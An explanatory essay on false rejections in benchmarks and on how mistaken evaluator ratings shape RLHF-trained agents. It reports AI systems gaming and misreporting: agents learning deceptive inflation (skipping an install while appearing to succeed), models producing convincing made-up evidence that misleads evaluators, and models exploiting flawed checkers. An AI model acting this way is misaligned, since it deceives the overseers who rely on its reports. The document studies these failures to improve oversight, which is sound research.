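As agents improve, wrong answer keys cause a larger share of rejections. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. An agent that solves half the problems has about 53 of every 100 answers rejected, and two or three of those are correct. An agent that solves 98% has about seven rejected, and five of those are correct.

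### What reviewers found among rejected answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found false rejections on a larger scale. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, attempted 502 questions from four sets of physics problems. The original marking rejected every attempt on 250 of the questions, and physics PhD students then reviewed these cases.

| Question set | Rejected | Flawed question or key | Marking error | Model's error |
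|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The marking errors are the clearest false rejections. In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the marking program gave no credit for the equivalent answer P/(3√6).

Some answer keys contained plain slips. One gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, where the correct answer was 2 − √2. Another error apparently came from applying a sound rule to a case it didn't cover, as Go players had done with the early 3-3 invasion. The question was whether an object pulled back to its resting point against resistance could ever get there sooner with less than a certain critical amount of resistance. The key's answer was no, presumably because textbooks teach that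 the critical amount brings the object to rest fastest. But that rule is about settling without overshooting. With less resistance, the object can reach the resting point sooner and then swing past it, so the model's "yes" was correct.

Not all of the 143 cases labelled as flawed questions or keys were false rejections. Some questions had no definite answer, and reviewers applied the label to any defective question or key, even when the model's answer was also wrong.

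The reviewers were fallible as well. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of those disagreements, one of the two had blamed the model. Even if the third review had found the model at fault in all 22, the model's errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 rejections. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have influenced some of them.

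After the researchers removed the flawed questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47% to 79%. This rise is not independent evidence that the reviewers were right, because they had examined only questions that the model failed. Dropping 86 failures from a set of 202 questions would raise a score of 47% to about 82% whether or not the questions were flawed.

### The key to Humanity's Last Exam

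HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam, including questions that models had apparently answered correctly. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several AI models attempted the question, and in-house experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689.

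The 1,143 revisions include questions where only the worked solution needed correcting, so that figure is not a count of wrong answer keys. But when the final answer had a fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

An earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts had spent only a few minutes checking each question. The organisers probably made this worse by keeping questions that leading models of the time failed, since models appear to fail even an easy question when its answer key is wrong.

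A revised answer key can also be disputed. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. Respondents had to say how often the second model accepts the drafted words if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the two. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer who measured the rate on real hardware might well get the original answer.

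### Tests that only accept the author's solution

Programming tests seem safer than an answer key because they run the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the code and a description of a bug or missing feature, but not the tests. Its change must pass both the tests for the fix and older tests that check whether anything else has broken.

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the new set.

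Many flaws survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular details of the implementation.
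- 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

These figures don't apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3. About 82 audited problems were flawed, which is 16% of all 500. The real share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are also flawed.

One of the 138 came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The person who originally fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions it. An agent that shows the type hints correctly but gives its function another name will still fail, because the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagrams.

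An agent can pass tests like these if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter as part of a later version of the software. Training on such tests would reward an agent for memorising the original fix, which is of little use on a new problem.

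OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these had tests that were too weak rather than too strict, so incomplete fixes passed. Simply loosening the strict tests would therefore risk replacing false rejections with false approvals.

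### Working code that a maintainer refuses

A maintainer, who looks after a project's code, may refuse a change that works. Suppose one agent fixes a bug by changing ten lines, and another copies 400 lines into a new file, corrects the copy and leaves the original in place. Both changes fix the bug, but after the second, every later change to that code has to be made twice, and someone will eventually forget. A maintainer who refuses the second change for this reason has not misjudged whether it works.

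Whether this refusal is a false rejection depends on the objective. If the task was only to fix the bug, the second change is correct but unacceptable to the maintainer. If the task was also to keep the code easy to maintain, the second change is worse than the first, and the maintainer is right to reject it. A single "fail" doesn't distinguish these cases. It would help to mark separately whether the code works and whether the maintainer would accept it, and to give a reason for any refusal.

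A maintainer could also have good reasons to want the name `get_annotation`, such as consistency with the rest of the project. In practice they would ask for it, and the contributor would rename the function in a minute. OpenAI points out that the original fixes often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The tests enforce what they agreed on, but the agent had no part in those exchanges.

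### The AI Clinician and sepsis

Disputes about medical treatment are much harder to settle than disputes about a physics answer or a program, which people can usually check by redoing the calculation or running the code. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still debate the right balance between the two.

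In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and recommended doses for that state. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

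This departed from normal practice. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, a separate study with its own learned policies, found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. Most doctors give two or three litres of fluid first.

In the patient records that Komorowski and colleagues set aside for testing, mortality was lower when doctors' doses matched the system's recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concludes from this that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes. That doesn't follow, because doctors choose doses partly based on how ill the patient is.

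Suppose the recommended doses make no difference. There are 100 mildly ill patients, of whom 10% die whatever the dose, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 50% die whatever the dose. Doctors happen to match the recommendation for 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones. Then 18% of the matched patients die, compared with 42% of the others, so following the recommendation appears to save lives. Researchers can adjust for the severity of illness in patients' records, but not for something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down.

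The more a policy differs from what doctors do, the fewer of the 17,083 patients can be used to judge it. If doctors match the system's recommendation in half of the blocks, independently each time, the chance that they match it ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Only about 17 patients would then have received the system's treatment in all ten.

Gottesman and colleagues (2019) raised both problems in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* and asked whether such systems would behave sensibly with new patients. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and disputed that it had learned the best treatment. These criticisms undermine the evidence for the system, but they don't show that the doctors' doses were better.

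A randomised trial avoids the first problem, because chance decides who gets which treatment. The CLOVERS trial (2023) assigned 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid. About 14% of the first group and 15% of the second died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice was probably neither a serious mistake nor a great improvement. But the trial didn't test doses chosen for each patient's state, which was the point of the system. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* says the clinical use of a similar algorithm for fluids remains limited without prospective studies, which follow new patients over time.

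In the prescribing study, intensive-care doctors saw cases drawn from 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI Clinician's doses differed from what doctors had originally given. Seeing the AI's recommendation changed what they prescribed. But without knowing the best dose for each patient, nobody can tell whether those changes made the prescriptions better or worse.

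## How mistaken ratings change the reward model and the agent

In RLHF, the reward model learns to predict mistaken ratings along with correct ones, and the agent then changes its behaviour to score well on the reward model. The harm depends more on whether the mistaken ratings tend to be wrong in the same direction than on how many there are.

### Careless and misinformed evaluators at the cliff

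With the cliff's true returns of 8 and 4, and β = 0.5 in the comparison formula, an evaluator with correct beliefs prefers the edge path with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (8 − 4))) = 0.88

Suppose this evaluator carelessly answers 10% of comparisons by tossing a coin. The probability of choosing the edge path falls from 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. An algorithm that doesn't account for the coin tosses will estimate the edge path's lead as 3.4 instead of the true 4. The edge path still ranks first, so the agent still takes it and loses no reward.

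The misinformed evaluator never tosses a coin, but wrongly expects a 10% chance of a fall and so values the edge path at −2.8. The probability of preferring it is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (−2.8 − 4))) = 0.03

The algorithm now concludes that the detour leads by 6.8. The agent takes the detour and collects 4 instead of 8.

Collecting more labels helps only with the careless evaluator. The table gives the chance that most of the answers favour the edge path.

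| Number of comparisons | Careless evaluator | Misinformed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 99.997% | Less than one in a trillion |

The standard error of the algorithm's estimate of the detour's lead falls from about 1.1 with 100 answers from the misinformed evaluator to about 0.1 with 10,000. The extra answers reduce the sampling noise but don't correct the error caused by the evaluator's false belief.

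Adding evaluators helps if enough of them have correct beliefs about the edge. If the rest believe it is dangerous, the pooled answers favour the detour once these misinformed evaluators make up about 45% of the group. The threshold is below half because the misinformed evaluators are more consistent. They pick the detour 97% of the time, while the others pick the edge path only 88% of the time.

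### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Experiments with real reward models show the same tolerance of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on a public set of human preferences after randomly swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger one required about 33%. A smaller gap can still favour the same answer. In the cliff example, swapping 16% of a well-informed evaluator's labels would shrink the edge path's fitted lead from 4 to 2.3.

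Random errors aren't entirely neutral, though, because a reward model can rely on superficial features when the labels contain no information about preferences. When *Aligning to Illusions* swapped half of the labels, which removes that information, the reward model still gave longer answers higher scores.

A systematic error can also do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings with several kinds of added error and tested them on clean data. A systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected the results, while replacing half of the labels with arbitrary ones lowered them moderately. Replacing all the labels left the model no better than chance. The shift probably did little harm because it kept most answers in the same order, as when a teacher marks everyone half a grade too low. The misinformed evaluator at the cliff marks down one correct behaviour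 in particular, which can change that order.

Filtering out bad labels may not help with this kind of error. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated walking robots on comparisons from a scripted teacher, and flipped 10 to 40% of the labels. In some conditions they flipped labels at random, and in others the chance of a flip depended on the behaviour, for example on how similar the two clips were or how hard the robot drove its joints. They tested RIME, a method designed to find and discard wrong labels. RIME did much worse with some of the errors that depended on behaviour than with random ones, and methods without a filter often did better.

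The cliff example suggests why structured errors can be hard to filter out. A filter usually discards labels that disagree with the rest. Only 3% of the misinformed evaluator's answers favour the edge path, so the filter would discard the only correct labels. But structured errors aren't always harder to handle. For a two-legged walker, Li and colleagues found that errors tied to joint effort did less harm than random ones.

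### The return as it appears to the evaluator

Lang and colleagues worked out what standard RLHF learns when evaluators can't see everything that matters. Their evaluator sees observations, such as the lines of a log, while the true course of events includes things the log leaves out. The analysis has four steps:

1. The agent produces a course of events, which has a true return.
2. The evaluator sees only the observations, and forms a belief about what happened. This belief gives a probability to each possible course of events.
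3. The evaluator averages the true returns of these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the observation return, or how good the behaviour appears.
4. The evaluator compares behaviours using the comparison formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

A standard algorithm treats the evaluator's answers as comparisons of true returns, as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers the return that each behaviour appears to have, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximise this apparent return. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same result from a more general model of what people believe. Even an algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs could recover the true return only in some cases.

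A behaviour's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. At least one of these errors is zero for any single behaviour, but a policy that behaves differently on different occasions can have a positive average of both.

A false belief about the ground fits this scheme if the evaluator sees only a planned route and not what happens on it. The edge path then has an apparent return of −2.8 and a true return of 8, giving an underestimation error of 10.8. The detour has no error. Some mistaken forecasts are harder to fit. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues consider only what happens during the interaction, while users of an AI system may also mispredict how its advice will affect them afterwards.

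### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An agent trained on apparent returns can gain in two ways. It can make the evaluator overrate it more, or it can make the evaluator underrate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure of each kind by comparing the trained policy with one that is optimal by the true return:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher than under the optimal policy, and so is the average apparent return.
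- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower than under the optimal policy, and so is the average true return.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan with the example of a child told by his parents to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is taking a detour through the living room with the broom so that his parents see him working. The detour makes the cleaning take longer, and his parents would rather watch television.

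Neither definition refers to what the agent thinks or intends. As Emmons explains, the agent can learn deceptive behaviour by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's mind.

Suppose one policy maximises apparent return but not true return, and another maximises true return but not apparent return. Lang and colleagues prove that the first policy, which RLHF favours, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

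The proof uses one identity. For any course of events, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. The same holds for a policy's averages:

average overestimation − average underestimation = average apparent return − average true return

The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal policy, so the difference between its apparent and true returns is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the RLHF policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal policy. More overestimation combined with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with a lower true return is overjustification.

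In the cliff example, switching from the edge path to the detour raises the apparent return by 6.8 and lowers the true return by 4. The right-hand side therefore rises by 10.8, which equals the underestimation error that the switch removes. So the misinformed evaluator teaches the agent overjustification. The agent gives up half its true return to avoid an action the evaluator underrates.

The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same situation always produces the same observation. If a log sometimes lost a line at random, the evaluator's choices would reflect an average over several possible logs. Because the logistic curve is nonlinear, an algorithm could no longer recover the average apparent return from those choices. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so it doesn't predict how large either failure will be in practice.

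The evaluator's ignorance of the policy also matters. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, individual mistakes would cancel out and the average apparent return would equal the true average. They call this case unrealistic, since an evaluator who knew that much would have little need to watch the agent.

### The silent installation

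One of their examples shows how a suspicious evaluator can make an agent worse. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. It has three options:

- **Install quietly.** The log records a failure but nothing if the installation succeeds.
- **Install with verbose output.** The log records either result, with a lot of detail that the user would rather not see.
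- **Skip NumPy.** The log records nothing.

A quiet success therefore looks the same as no attempt. In Lang and colleagues' simulation, an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, and verbose output reduces the value of a success by 1. Installing quietly has a true return of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, the highest available.

The agent's learning depends on how the evaluator interprets an empty log. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent succeeded silently values the log at 0.5, while one who thinks the chance is 90% values it at 4.5.

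| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return to the distrustful evaluator (10%) | Apparent return to the trusting evaluator (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The distrustful evaluator wrongly rejects the quiet installation, so the agent learns to produce verbose output that nobody wants. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true reward by 0.5. The trusting evaluator teaches the agent to skip the installation and take credit for it, which lowers the true reward by 2. This meets the definitions of both failures, because the evaluator now overrates the agent and no longer underrates its occasional quiet success.

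Choosing a level of trust between these two extremes doesn't fix the problem. With these numbers, the agent learns to produce verbose output if the evaluator gives a quiet success less than a 30% chance, and learns to skip installing NumPy if they give it more. Skipping always appears better than installing quietly, because it produces the same empty log without the risk of a visible failure. A developer who noticed the verbose logs and told evaluators to be less suspicious could easily end up with an agent that doesn't install NumPy.

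The simulation confirmed the calculation. Standard RLHF produced an agent with verbose output in all ten training runs with the distrustful evaluator, and an agent that skipped NumPy in all ten with the trusting one. However, a program simulated both evaluators using the exact choice probabilities from the formula, so the simulation shows that the algorithm behaves as the theory predicts but doesn't test whether people read logs this way.

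An evaluator's suspicion can also make an agent attempt something it should leave alone. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the remaining task is to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working, with a success worth 10 and a failure worth −5. Attempting it has an expected return of −3.5, so the agent should stop. But an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log might be 90% sure that the agent tried, failed and hid the error. If they value a hidden failure at −6, worse than an open one, stopping appears to have a return of −5.4. An open attempt still appears to be worth −3.5, so in the simulation the agent learned to make an attempt that would probably fail, to show that it wasn't hiding anything.

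Overjustification may not always be bad. Filan remarks in the interview that someone who worries about what an agent is doing, or who has to design the next version, might welcome one that gives up a little reward to keep people informed. This is a fair point about verbose logs, but it is an objection to the assumed reward, which should not penalize verbose output if the user values being able to check the agent's work. The objection is weaker in the cliff example, where the evaluator learns nothing from the detour about whether the edge is safe.

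### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Developers of language models usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. In the standard form of this limit, the best policy for a choice between two options satisfies

odds after training = odds before training × exp(learned lead / λ)

where λ sets how strongly the limit holds, and the lead is the number that goes into the logistic function (β times the difference in return). For the misinformed evaluator at the cliff, this is −3.4. With λ = 1, an agent that started by taking each route half the time ends up taking the edge path 3% of the time, just as often as the evaluator prefers it. With λ = 0.5, it takes the edge path about 0.1% of the time.

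With weaker limits, slight preferences among raters can therefore change the agent's behaviour a lot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases that depend on raters' state when they judge, considers a shift in the preference for one type of answer from 50% to 53%. In the formula, this is a reward difference of only 0.12. But with λ = 0.1, an agent that previously gave both types equally often would give the favoured type 77% of the time.

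Trained reward models can be much more biased than this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made pairs of answers that differed in a feature such models are known to favour, and compared the models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The paper suggests that standard training magnifies slight patterns in the preference data. If so, correcting evaluators' worst mistakes would not be enough, because the reward model can exaggerate the small ones that remain.

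Direct preference optimisation removes one source of error by leaving out the separate reward model, but it still learns from the mistaken ratings. The method adjusts the policy until the change in its odds, multiplied by λ, matches the evaluators' choices. At the cliff, it would fit −3.4 directly and arrive at the same policy as before. Lang and colleagues make the general argument using inverse preference learning, a broader method that includes direct preference optimisation. It converges on a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches the evaluators' judgements. If those judgements reflect apparent returns, the implicit reward does too.

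### Losing a strategy before anyone sees it work

Watching the agent cross the edge safely many times could correct the false belief. But as training continues, the agent crosses less often, so evaluators see fewer safe crossings. Suppose the agent starts by taking each route half the time and makes ten runs between updates. If each update halves the odds of taking the edge path, the expected number of crossings is 5 in the first round, 3.3 in the second, 2 in the third and 1.1 in the fourth. The expected total over all of training is about 13.

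Thirteen safe crossings are weak evidence against a 10% risk of falling, because an agent facing that risk would still cross safely 13 times in a row about a quarter of the time. That chance falls to 1% only after 44 safe crossings. Even an evaluator who sees every run and updates sensibly could be unsure whether the edge is safe when the agent stops using it, and the agent then produces no more evidence. When a strategy takes several steps, the agent may also stop taking the first step before it has learned the rest.

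Developers can slow this process by making the agent explore, limiting how far each round of training changes the policy, or keeping old versions of the agent. But more exploration helps only if someone measures the outcome by a standard other than the original rating, because the same reward model will give low scores to another 100 crossings too.

### Systematic errors traced into trained language models

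Some of the best evidence on how wrong marks affect training comes from automatic checkers, because researchers can control which errors the checkers make. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums with decimals. In each step, a model wrote four answers to each question, and training favoured the answers that scored above the average of the four. The researchers altered a perfect checker to make chosen errors, and used the original to track how often the answers were correct.

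Random errors mostly slowed learning, and the models eventually reached a similar score. False rejections that depended on the form of an answer had much the same effect. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common format for formulas, the model stopped using that format and then improved as usual.

In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, it wrongly rejected nearly all correct answers, but one model learned to write in Chinese and improved after a longer delay. The other model filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused errors in the program that detected the language.

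Systematic false approvals did more damage. A checker that accepted near misses was soon approving almost everything, and the models stopped improving. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the larger model learned to write what looked like program code, with a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports that this model's share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

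How often a checker erred at the start of training did not reliably predict how good the resulting models were. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer errors at first than the checker that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models, probably because it trained them to give answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

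In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the models could easily avoid false rejections by switching languages. This didn't lower their true score, because a correct answer in Chinese is worth as much as one in English. The results therefore show only how false rejections affect a model that has an equally good alternative. Rejecting an unfamiliar strategy does the most harm when nothing else works as well, as at the cliff, where the only alternative to the rejected path is worth half as much. Egashira and colleagues also note that if a checker rejects every answer to questions from some field, the model can't learn that field at all.

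### When an average error rate misleads

Gupta and Joshi explain the effect of random errors with a simple quantity:

J = 1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate

If a checker approves 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference, called J, is 0.6, so the model still learns to favour correct answers, but from a weaker signal. If J is 0, the model learns nothing useful, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

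Models can tolerate a lot of random error. Human raters' random mistakes did little harm in most of the Atari games. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when they reversed none. But another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

The formula assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, which is false for unintuitive behaviour. Suppose one correct answer in 20 is unfamiliar, and evaluators reject 90% of these but only 2% of familiar correct answers. Suppose they also approve 15% of wrong answers. Overall, they reject only 6.4% of correct answers, and J is high, at 0.79. But an unfamiliar correct answer receives an average reward of 0.10, while a wrong answer receives 0.15. Training will therefore discourage the unfamiliar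 answer even when the only alternative is wrong.

Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without an answer key and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If human evaluators err in a similar way, they will most often reject correct answers on the hardest problems, where a capable agent has the most to add.

The measured harm from ordinary false rejections is smaller. In an audit of about 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these used unexpected notation, formatting or language. Repairing such errors raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. False approvals also tend to lower the model's score more than false rejections do at the same J. In a programming experiment with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections,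 14.6 when most were false approvals, and 20.8 without errors. These studies compare automatic checkers on tasks with definite answers, so the relative harm of the two errors could be different when people rate advice or plans.

Evidence on false approvals also comes from human evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness, which looks like deceptive inflation. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 41% to 48% with a general reward model, and from 43% to 59% with one trained for the task.

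Training had changed the agent's answers, which changed how often the same kind of evaluator misjudged them. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false approvals and false rejections separately, on the agent's own answers, at both the start and end of training.

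## Whether to approve actions the evaluator does not understand

An evaluator who can't see the purpose of an action still has to rate it. If the agent settled on the action after a lot of training, the action probably earns a high reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the strategy may be good and new to people, or it may be bad and score well only because the reward is wrong in unfamiliar situations. The agent may also have made a mistake, as strong Go programs sometimes do.

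In Go, the reward for winning is exactly what the designer wants, so a strange move by a strong program is either good or a mistake. Most tasks have no such reward, and an action that exploits the scoring can look just like a discovery. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, uses a person judging an AlphaGo move to illustrate how hard it is to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor.

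### The approval threshold

Suppose an opaque action gains 4 if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad, while rejecting it gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the action is good, approving it pays when

4 × p − 100 × (1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 100/104, or about 96%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The threshold at the cliff was also about 96%.

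The threshold drops quickly when errors are cheap or someone can reverse them.

| What happens if the action is bad | Loss | Approve if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The damage is permanent | 100 | 96% |
| Someone can undo nine tenths of the damage | 10 | 71% |
| The loss is as large as the possible gain | 4 | 50% |
| The agent wastes a little time | 1 | 20% |

An evaluator who is 90% sure that an action is good should reject it in the first row and approve it in the others. Nine in ten rejections in the first row would be false, even though the evaluator was right to make each one. A high rate of false rejections is therefore not always a sign of poor judgement.

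Rejecting an action can also be risky, because the familiar alternative may carry its own risks. If the alternative loses 20 on average, the threshold for approving the opaque action falls from 96% to 77%.

### Trading one error for the other

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to approve each of 100 actions they do not understand. They think 50 are each 98% likely to be good, 30 are each 80% likely and 20 are each 30% likely, and these estimates are accurate. The table shows what happens as the evaluator becomes more lenient, if each good action they approve brings a gain of 4.

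| Actions approved | False approvals | False rejections | Total if a bad action loses 100 | Total if a bad action loses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 most promising | 1 | 30 | 96 | 192 |
| The 80 most promising | 7 | 6 | −408 | 264 |
| All 100 | 21 | 0 | −1,784 | 232 |

If each false approval carries a loss of 100, it is best to accept 30 more false rejections to avoid six false approvals. If the loss is only 4, that policy is too strict. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the evaluator needs better information to reduce both.

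Training on the evaluator's marks can also make these estimates too high, because it produces more actions that merely look promising.

### False approvals after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known measurements of this effect. It compared small language models before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. For the reading questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model built from people's preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

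The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models backed wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read but tended to pass the few tests evaluators wrote. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

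The paper gives no rate of false rejections, but its other figures show roughly how that rate changed. False approvals and false rejections both raise the error rate, but false approvals raise the approval rate while false rejections lower it. If the share of correct answers stays the same, the change in false rejections, as a share of all answers, is half the difference between the change in the error rate and the change in the approval rate (error minus approval).

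For programs, evaluators' errors rose by 14.4 percentage points and their approval by 14.3, so false rejections hardly changed. By the same calculation, false rejections fell by about 1 point with the general reward model and rose by about 5 points with the task-specific one. Correctness did change slightly, which would shift these results by half the size of that change. The evaluators had therefore become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not simply more lenient, since leniency alone would have cut false rejections.

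In an experiment described in an appendix, the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead. The models answered correctly more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing often chose "unsure", which the study counted as not approving. Some of those answers were presumably correct, so the study would have counted them as false rejections.

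### How far the 2024 result can be trusted

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading questions. During training, it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

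Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the model's passages and hid them from the reward model, the model hardly did better than chance, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything.

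Because of this criticism, the figures shouldn't be used as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. But the human evaluators still approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions. The flaw also makes the experiment a closer match for opaque actions. A reward model without access to the passage resembles an evaluator who can't follow a plan, since both can reward only how convincing something looks.

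### Rewarding only what the evaluator can follow

Farquhar and colleagues designed a method for training agents, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), that doesn't rely on the evaluator noticing exploits. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its return. Under MONA, the agent maximises

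rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the action, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action will help later. The evaluator makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

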